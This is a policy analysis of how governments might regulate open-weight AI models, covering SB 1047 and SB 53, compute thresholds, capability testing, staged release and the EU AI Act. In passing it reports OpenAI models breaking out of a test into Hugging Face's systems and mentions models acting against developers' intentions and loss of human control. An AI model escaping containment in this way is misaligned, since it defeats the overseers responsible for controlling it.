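Some dangers are also harder to study than others. A laboratory can quickly count how often a model insults people, but it can't reproduce the model's effect on a whole society. There is no data on events that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a 5% chance of exploding on each flight would complete nine flights 63% of the time, so nine successful flights are weak evidence of safety. The same applies to a few years of open releases without a catastrophe.

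Casper and colleagues also raise concerns about who is asking for more evidence. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to companies that it did not list, including Meta's vice president for AI research. A notice was later added to the article that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues compare such calls for more evidence to those of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which asked for more research in order to delay regulation.

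The comparison with tobacco is a fair warning about motives, but by the mid-1960s doctors had strong statistical evidence that smoking killed people, and nobody has comparable evidence about open text models. There are also commercial interests on both sides of the debate over open models, since companies that sell closed models may gain from rules that burden open ones.

*Pitfalls* is about AI in general, but its argument is stronger for open weights because a government cannot withdraw a model after its release, even if it later finds proof of danger.

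### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues divide regulation into two kinds. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. The researchers accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that a government needs process rules more when it knows less.

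One group of researchers lists 15 goals for rules on advanced AI. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, get an independent assessment, describe their security and report serious incidents. Governments would set up testing institutes and protect whistleblowers. By the researchers' count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, China three, and the United States and Britain one each.

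Without a duty to keep records, a company has a reason not to write dangers down, because an engineer's email about a flaw can become evidence against it in court. Lawyers advise companies accordingly. If every developer had to document its risks, companies would no longer gain by leaving them unrecorded, and a court could compare one company's precautions with another's.

Both camps want testing before release, more disclosure, incident reports and protection for outside researchers. But Bommasani's camp would encourage the testing, while Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require it. Neither position by itself supports an immediate ban on open weights.

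Process rules also have limits. One of the 15 goals is for developers to monitor how people use their models, but the developer of an open model cannot see private use. If an open model cannot meet a process rule, the rule is in practice a ban. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registration negligible, which is plausible for a form but less so for an independent assessment that delays a release by months.

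### When a delay is worth its cost

A hypothetical example shows what the choice depends on. A developer wants to publish a model that would bring the public a benefit B in each of two six-month periods. There is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause a one-time harm H. The government can allow the release now or delay it for one period while officials test the model.

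Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring the public a benefit B in each of two periods, with a 1% chance of causing harm H. If the government allows the release now, the expected net benefit is 2B − 0.01H. If it waits one period for a perfect test, the public loses the first period's benefit and has a 99% chance of receiving the second, which is worth 0.99B. Waiting is better when H is more than 101B. If the benefit is $1 billion a period, the harm would have to exceed $101 billion.

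Suppose instead that the test misses half of all dangerous models. Waiting is then worth 0.995B − 0.005H, and it pays only if H is more than 201B. Other changes matter even more:

| Situation | Waiting pays if H is more than |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of danger, perfect test | 101B |
| 1% chance, test misses half of dangerous models | 201B |
| 10% chance, perfect test | 11B |
| 0.1% chance, perfect test | 1,001B |
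| 1% chance, perfect test, but the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after one period and prevent 90% of the harm | 1,000B |

Someone who puts the chance of danger at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% will disagree about waiting even if they accept the same test results. The last row shows the effect of irreversibility. A developer can withdraw a closed service when something goes wrong but can't recall released weights, so there is much less reason to delay a closed service.

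The example assumes that the test costs nothing and never labels a safe model dangerous, that a dangerous model does the same harm whenever it comes out, and that the delay lasts only one period. It gives money the same value in both periods and treats a small chance of disaster as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. A government would wait at a lower H if it wanted extra protection against disasters, or if it let the developer offer the model as a hosted service during the test. If that service gave the public 80% of the benefit without the danger, the first threshold would fall from 101B to about 20B.

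The example also assumes that nobody else publishes an equivalent model. If a foreign developer does, attackers and users can both turn to it, so waiting prevents less harm and users lose less by it. If the harm prevented and the benefit lost shrink by the same proportion, the threshold for waiting stays at 101B, but the decision matters less. The threshold changes if they shrink by different proportions. Suppose attackers would do 90% of the harm anyway with the foreign model, but users would get only half the benefit from it because hospitals and public bodies are reluctant to use it. The threshold then rises to 505B. If attackers would instead do half the harm with it and users would get 90% of the benefit, the threshold falls to about 20B.

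The capability gap of some months also limits how long a delay is useful. Once other developers have caught up, further delay adds little safety.

### California's attempt to act early

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) as Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. As introduced, it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. Before training such a model, the developer had to determine whether it could rule out certain dangers, such as the model helping someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the developer couldn't rule these out, it had to be able to shut down the model and all copies and modified versions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047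 (Wiener)* (2024) called this shutdown ability a "kill switch".

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, which they cannot do once strangers have downloaded them. A developer could avoid this duty by ruling out dangers from its model, including those that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned it. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, called this nearly impossible in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It pointed out that no open model had yet reached the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, and warned that the bill would freeze open development at its 2024 level.

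Wiener changed the bill several times. By June the shutdown duty applied only to models that developers controlled, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said the open-source community could "rest easy". The bill now covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, explains the later changes. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties. Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and they faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* notes that many of the changes followed suggestions from Anthropic.

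The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, still treated open developers differently in practice. It prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a version someone else had modified, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer of an open model would therefore have had to consider what people could do after removing its safeguards. However, the text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, a rough form of the marginal-risk test.

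Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known case against the bill. In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) predicted that it would devastate open-source development, cripple university research and make developers overcautious, while doing nothing about bias or deepfakes. Her main objection concerning open source was to the kill switch requirement, which by then no longer applied to downloaded copies. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that the bill's demands were a bare minimum. He argued that nobody could undo a release, that companies should not evaluate themselves, and that Congress was too gridlocked to act.

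Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open models. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought a rule should depend on where people used a model and whether it handled sensitive data or critical decisions. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wanted a different early rule, based on evidence about how AI was developing.

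### How the predictions have fared

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can check whether it would have crippled open development or university research. American companies have since lost the lead in open models to Chinese companies with no such law in place in the United States.

Li's complaint about deepfakes has held up, because fake sexual images remain the best-documented harm from open models. Bengio had cited an open model that people used to make child sexual abuse images as proof that a release cannot be undone. The bill would not have covered that model, because image generators of the time cost far less than $100 million to train and the bill dealt with harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

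The same images support Newsom's point that small models can be dangerous. For hacking, the evidence so far goes against it, because the open models that have alarmed governments, such as Kimi K3, are very large.

The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines run amok. That claim looks weaker after 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems, and Kimi K3.1 Pro completed attacks on simulated company networks. Neither event came close to the damage the bill described, and nobody has traced harm on that scale to an open model. But two years without a disaster do not prove the bill's supporters wrong, because that is what one would expect if the chance of a disaster was 1%.

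Opponents also asked legislators to let the US AI Safety Institute finish its work first, and Newsom cited the institute in his veto message. Less than four months after the veto, Trump revoked Biden's order, and CAISI later replaced the institute. In July 2026, Axios reported that there were still no detailed safety standards for American models. Senator Wiener had warned of "continuing paralysis" in Congress in a statement from his office after the veto, and said that nobody could enforce voluntary commitments. He and Bengio have been right about federal inaction so far.

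California moved towards rules that produce evidence. Li and Bommasani contributed to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which a state working group published in June 2025. That September Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which relies mainly on published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

### Targeted rules and limits in 2026

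The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the national argument. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic as the most prominent holdout from the industry letter on open weights, and some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei, in his post of 27 July, called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That reasoning is sound, because a criminal can download the weights even if companies are forbidden to use them.

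Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than America's and use them for conquest or repression. This danger would exist whether or not the government published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret. He also feared that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic proposed ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and testing all sufficiently capable models before release.

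Amodei based his argument about chips on the observed relation between computing power and ability, and concluded that China could not overtake the United States without American chips. The test results are consistent with that claim but don't prove it. K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model at hacking only after newer American models had moved ahead. The evidence on distillation is weaker. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported strong suspicions of industrial-scale distillation but no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Anthropic's Mythos.

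Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* adds that Anthropic sells its own models to the US government and for defence. The law firm concludes that Anthropic's argument about China is about which country has a capability rather than about safety, though it says the argument may be right as American policy.

Mandatory testing has the widest support of the three measures, and it could provide evidence that both Bommasani's camp and Casper's want. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. He also wanted tests to determine whether powerful models help attackers more than defenders. His example of slow defence in biology was the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. US regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, but making and distributing enough doses took much longer.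 The evidence that AI would speed up attackers is weaker, since novices doing laboratory work gained little from using 2025 models.

Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. Moonshot has taken a small step towards this by running its models as hosted services before publishing them, but it did not have to act on what British and American testers found.

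OpenAI signed the industry letter and told Axios that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness". It wanted a national framework for evaluating new models quickly but did not explain how the framework would apply to open models. Its support for testing looks weaker than Anthropic's. In Massachusetts, Anthropic backed a version of a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

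Others would restrict models that fail a test. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control, with access to the American market depending on the result. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would restrict Chinese models more, citing K3's coding ability, low price and lack of guardrails. In the joint British and American tests, K3 attempted every attack the testers set, which supports the point about guardrails.

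Keeping a model off the market would mainly affect companies that sell or host it. This could stop an attacker who depends on a hosting company, as the Russian-linked group behind LAMEHUG did, but not one with a private copy.

If the developer's own government limited a model before publication, the limit would affect both kinds of attacker. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggested in July that Beijing's support for open models might now need limits. It noted that K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a ranking of models for programming websites, which is evidence of commercial strength but only weak evidence of danger. AISI's results on K3.1 Pro are better evidence for such a limit, but they came too late to affect that model's release.

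## Choosing which models a rule covers

By July 2025 Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues, and no institute could test them all. A government that wants to require tests, reports or a delay before publication therefore has to define which models the rule covers. Governments and their advisers have used or proposed five main criteria.

| Criterion | What a regulator must know | When it can know | How a developer could fall on the wrong side |
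|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | An efficient method yields a dangerous model below the line, or a wasteful one puts a harmless model above it |
| Measured capability | What the model can do when testers try hard | After training, and again after each big change | Weak tests miss an ability, or a poor test exaggerates one |
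| Developer size | Yearly revenue, including affiliates | After the financial year ends | A small laboratory publishes a very capable model |
| Licence terms | What the licence allows | On publication | One extra restriction costs the developer an exemption |
| Country of origin | Who trained the model, and from what | On publication, if the developer is honest | A local company fine-tunes a foreign model |

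California's SB 53, the narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall only on those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the Californian law into practice.

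California reviews its definitions every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the department has to consider, including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can check who is covered. No criterion does well on all three and also separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

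### Counting operations

Legislators like training compute because a developer can calculate it from its own plans. For a language model, pre-training takes roughly this many operations:

operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

A model's active weights are the ones it uses to process a given token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so the active number can be far smaller than the total. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. During training, working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per active weight for each token.

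If a developer trains on 30 trillion tokens, a model with 50 billion active weights needs 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and one with 100 billion needs 1.8 × 10²⁵. The European Union sets its threshold for the most demanding duties at 10²⁵, so the first model falls just below it and the second above. Both are well under the 10²⁶ threshold in a US export rule of January 2025. At this token count, a model would need about 56 billion active weights to cross the European threshold and about 556 billion to cross the American one.

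The formula does not include a model's total number of weights. A model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would stay under the European line if trained on the same 30 trillion tokens while using only 50 billion weights per token. A developer close to the line could also get under it by training on slightly less text, with little effect on what the model can do.

The formula leaves out any computation after pre-training. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training software strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If this added 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to the smaller model, the total would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, and the developer would cross the European threshold in the last weeks of work. SB 53's count includes reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in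 Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

A cumulative count raises a problem for open models, because different developers may train the same model at different stages. A start-up might use 10²² operations to fine-tune a model that somebody else trained with 10²⁶, adding 0.01% to the total. If a rule counts the original run towards the start-up's total, the start-up faces heavy duties for a small change. But if the rule ignores the original run, nobody may be responsible for the altered version.

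Outsiders can check only part of the calculation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its weights and see how many are active, but has to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. For a closed model, outsiders usually know neither the number of weights nor the number of tokens.

### How a compute threshold ages

Compute is a proxy for ability, and the relation between the two changes as researchers find better ways to train models. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They combined the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. They then used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much the score rises with extra compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement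 in leading models to better methods.

At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and about 3 × 10²⁴ in January 2027. The number of operations needed would have fallen below the European threshold in spring 2026, after about 15 months.

The true rate could be very different. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mainly because the three Llama generations give different results. Llama 2 implies a fourfold improvement and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold improvement. At fiftyfold a year, the figure for January 2027 would be 4 × 10²². An older measurement suggests a slower rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that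 rate, the figure would be 3.4 × 10²⁵. Legislators can expect a fixed line to go out of date, but they have no reliable formula for lowering it.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute already misses many leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than that, even counting reinforcement learning (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of those models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, guessed that the strongest models, such as Mythos and Fable, used more.

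The disclosure shows how SB 53 could fail to cover capable models. The law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic may choose to publish a report for a Claude model below that threshold, but the law doesn't require one, however capable the model is.

Others complain that compute thresholds cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary companies will train models that only the richest could once afford. In October 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks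 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used to train leading models.

Kaplan's statement came four days later. If most new Claude models used less than 10²⁶, they used less than ten times the compute at Anthropic's proposed threshold. Sacks may still be right about other companies' largest models, and Anthropic has an interest in defending its own bill.

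The same threshold can cover too many companies and still miss dangerous models. Which fault matters more depends on the threshold's purpose. It has to fall as methods improve if it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, but it may have to rise as models grow if it is meant to cover only the few leading ones. For open weights, the most important models are those more capable than anything people can already download, because they add the most risk. The number of operations used in training cannot identify these models.

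OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another metric, pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first long training run. He suggested that AI companies use it, along with other measurements, to set limits they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects improvements in pre-training that a count of operations misses. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage where models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in their ability to hack.

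### Testing ability directly

A government could instead cover any model that can do a particular dangerous thing. Some developers' safety policies already work this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says they name in advance an ability that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon. Such a rule would still cover a model if better training methods let it gain the ability with a sixth of the compute.

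Developers learn whether the rule applies only after they have paid for the training. Test results depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a rule covers any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 15% chance of solving each task per attempt. With one attempt at each task, it scores about 15% and is not covered. With five independent attempts, it scores about 56% and is covered. The rule therefore has to fix the number of attempts, the tools, the token budget and the amount of fine-tuning, although an attacker faces no such limits. A company that tests its own model has a reason not to try too hard. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that policymakers expect them to play.

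Benchmarks also become less useful for telling models apart as scores rise. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A legal cut-off at 85% would have singled out the most advanced models in 2023 but would be of little use now. Officials can replace an outdated benchmark with another that tests the same ability, but developers may dispute the replacement.

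A rule based on a single score for overall ability could still miss a model that has a modest score but is unusually good at hacking, because models can do better on some tasks than their overall scores predict. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse than predicted on a test involving images.

Models also improve after release, as people fine-tune them or connect them to better tools. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A developer can retest its own versions but may never learn about other people's, so its tests before release also have to account for changes that others might make.

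Anthropic's draft bill uses a compute threshold of 10²⁵ to identify frontier models. A model could be kept off the market only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). This split makes sense because developers know early whether to prepare for scrutiny, while any restriction depends on evidence about the model itself. The bill would still miss dangerous models trained with little compute, such as specialised biology models. A power for officials to designate smaller models for testing could close that gap, but small developers would then be less sure whether the rule covered them.

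Officials also may not hear about what a covered model does. California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

### Revenue, licences and nationality

Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and a revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance. But a laboratory that gives its models away may earn little, even if the models are highly capable. Counting affiliates' revenue covers a laboratory with a rich parent company, but not one funded by investors. SB 53 also uses the previous year's revenue, so a start-up whose revenue jumped from $100 million to $2 billion would spend the whole year of the jump under the lighter duties.

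Licence tests usually exempt developers whose terms let anyone use, change and share a model. A regulator only has to read the licence to apply one. But a developer that forbids military use, as Meta did, may lose the exemption because its licence is no longer fully open, while one that allows every use keeps it. Tse and colleagues note that such restrictions also tend to get lost when people upload altered versions of a model. If a rule also required developers to share training data, none of the sixteen releases that Mozilla examined would qualify. Licence terms are a reasonable way to decide who deserves lighter paperwork, but a regulator can learn little from them about which models are dangerous.

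A country-of-origin test is easy to apply to a model that comes straight from the Chinese developers Moonshot or DeepSeek. It is much harder to apply to the many American models built on Chinese ones, because a regulator would have to decide how much further training makes a model American. Researchers can sometimes infer which model another descends from, or hide a mark in the weights that survives some changes. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both methods with some effort. Origin may matter to a government that worries about depending on a rival, but it does not show what a model can do, so a rule aimed only at Chinese models would not cover an equally dangerous American one.

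### Matching openness to tested risk

Each of these criteria determines whether a rule covers a model. Two proposals would instead let the risk found in testing determine how openly a developer may share a model.

Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish most models freely. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it. They compare this with dbGaP, an American store of genetic data, and UK Biobank, both of which vet their users. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment without access to the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

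Vetted downloads are the weakest part of this scheme, because one leak can make a model public permanently. As an invented example, if 200 research groups each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 87%. A sandbox avoids most of this risk but limits what researchers can do with the model.

Özcan and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that a release is safe. NTIA's test for limiting access put that burden on the government. A model with inconclusive test results would be restricted under the first approach and published under the second.

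They set no numerical thresholds and want government safety institutes to develop them. They argue for common standards partly by comparing two models from 2025. Anthropic had flagged a potentially high risk that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks, yet anyone could download its weights. The comparison shows how differently companies treat models of similar overall ability, but general benchmarks do not measure whether R1 could help with weapons as much as Opus 4.

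Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** The developer may publish the weights, because the risks from the model and from likely altered versions are broadly acceptable.
- **Yellow:** The developer restricts the release or carries it out in stages, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering a hosted service first.
- **Red:** The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

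The zone depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and how much harm society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" of all four rather than a separate test for each. They think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, but they do not say how much lower.

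They also base the amount of scrutiny on how a release compares with the best closed models. A release that surpasses them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simple checks. This saves effort, but the standard loosens whenever closed models improve. In a year, an open model with the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro might count as well below the best closed models, although it could still break into the same networks.

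Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights once Z.ai itself considered the evaluations and preparations complete. A government that wanted staged release to do more than delay publication would need the power to block publication.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue wants to publish the larger model from the earlier calculation. Training the model took 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below California's, and the company's revenue is too low for California's heaviest duties. Neither the number of operations nor the revenue measures what the model can do.

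Officials test the model on a set of hacking tasks, with a cut-off of 50%. The model solves 40% as the company trained it and 60% after the testers spend a week fine-tuning it. The best open model already available solves 55% after the same fine-tuning. If the company offered only a hosted service without fine-tuning, officials could rely mainly on the 40% result and the service's filters. Because the company wants to publish the weights, the 60% result matters more.

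Officials can accept the same test results and still place the model in different zones. One who compares it with existing open models sees an increase of five percentage points and may choose green. Another applies the cut-off and chooses yellow. A third expects a well-funded team to reach 75% within six months, thinks this would make serious attacks possible, and chooses red. They disagree about the baseline, the meaning of the cut-off and the skill of future attackers.

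Suppose officials settle on yellow. The company runs the model as a hosted service for three months and gives early access to security firms, which repair 300 software flaws that the model finds. Officials must then decide whether defenders have had enough time. They know how many flaws were repaired, but the importance of that number depends on how many similar flaws remain, which nobody knows.

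Özcan and colleagues' scheme would also require officials to judge whether the model has a clear scientific benefit. If it does, researchers with credentials could download it. Small businesses would not get the weights of a model used mainly to provide them with cheap programming, however large the savings.

Officials could make these decisions more predictable by publishing, before the tests, the baseline, the cut-off, their allowance for stronger fine-tuning, and the evidence that would move a model from yellow to green. The company could then challenge a specific assumption before spending money on training.

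## European Union rules for open models

The European Union's AI Act allows anyone to publish a model's weights without a permit. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but exempts developers of open models from some of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

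As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A large model that only plays chess or transcribes speech does not qualify. A model that works only with DNA and proteins, like Evo, probably would not qualify either, even if it could help someone design a virus.

### Which duties an open model escapes

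The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use the model. It does not have to publish the training data, so the EU's test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

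| Duty | Closed model | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
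| Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Legislators said they made the exemption because open models can help research and economic growth, and because publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. Two duties remain because publishing the weights does not reveal which texts a developer used, or whether it respected authors who had refused permission.

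A model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission says only that an open licence is not enough to exempt such a model from the rules. The likely reason is that publishing weights does not give officials the results of the developer's safety tests or reduce the danger.

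### Licences, money and modifications

A licence fails the Commission's test if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution of the model, or requires a special licence above a certain number of users. A developer may check users' identities if the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the limits are proportionate and objective. A ban on military use, such as Meta's, might therefore be acceptable.

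Charging for the model also ends the exemption. The Commission counts indirect charges, such as making users buy support that the model needs to work, or offering the model only on a website with advertising. Requiring users' personal data in return for access usually counts too. But a developer can sell optional extras, including a premium version, if the open model remains free and usable without them. A company that gives away weights and earns money from hosting can therefore keep the exemption.

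Somebody who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The start-up in the earlier example, which used 10²² operations to fine-tune a model trained with 10²⁶, would have to use over 3,000 times as much compute to exceed that threshold. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

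This compute threshold spares small companies, but it also exempts anyone who only removes a model's safeguards, because that takes a tiny fraction of the compute. The Commission justifies the threshold by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effect of larger changes, which implies that the developer should foresee the effect of smaller ones.

### Kimi K3 under the Act

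Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. The Act raises these questions about it:

1. Is K3 a general-purpose model? It writes text and code, and training a model of its size and ability must have taken far more than 10²³ operations, so it is.
2. Did Moonshot put it on the EU market? Offering a hosted service in Europe counts, and so does posting a free download that Europeans can use. The duties fall on Moonshot, not on the website that stores the file.
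3. When did the duties begin? They applied at once, because K3 came out after 2 August 2025. Developers of earlier models, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027.
4. Does K3 have systemic risk? Its size does not settle this. If Moonshot expected to cross 10²⁵ operations, it had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.
5. If K3 has systemic risk, what does the licence change? It changes nothing, and Moonshot has every duty in the table.
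6. If K3 does not have systemic risk, is it exempt? That depends on the licence, on any charges, and on what Moonshot published. Its paid hosted service would not count against it, since anyone can use the weights without buying anything. But the exemption could not have applied between 16 and 27 July, when K3 was available only as a service.

The fourth question leaves the most room for argument. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model does not match the most advanced ones. Moonshot could point to the British and American tests, in which K3 was well behind American models at hacking. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level that rises over time, so an open model that is some months behind might fall outside the category even if it is more dangerous than any model people could download before. The developer would have to prove its case, and the Commission would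 consider how far the model was above the threshold. The Commission would not accept safeguards as a reason to leave a model out of the category, which makes particular sense for open models.

### What the Code of Practice asks before release

Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers only models with systemic risk. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

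Companies that sign the chapter agree to examine at least four dangers before release: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. For each one, they define measurable levels of risk and add a safety margin. They release the model only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they do not need the AI Office's approval.

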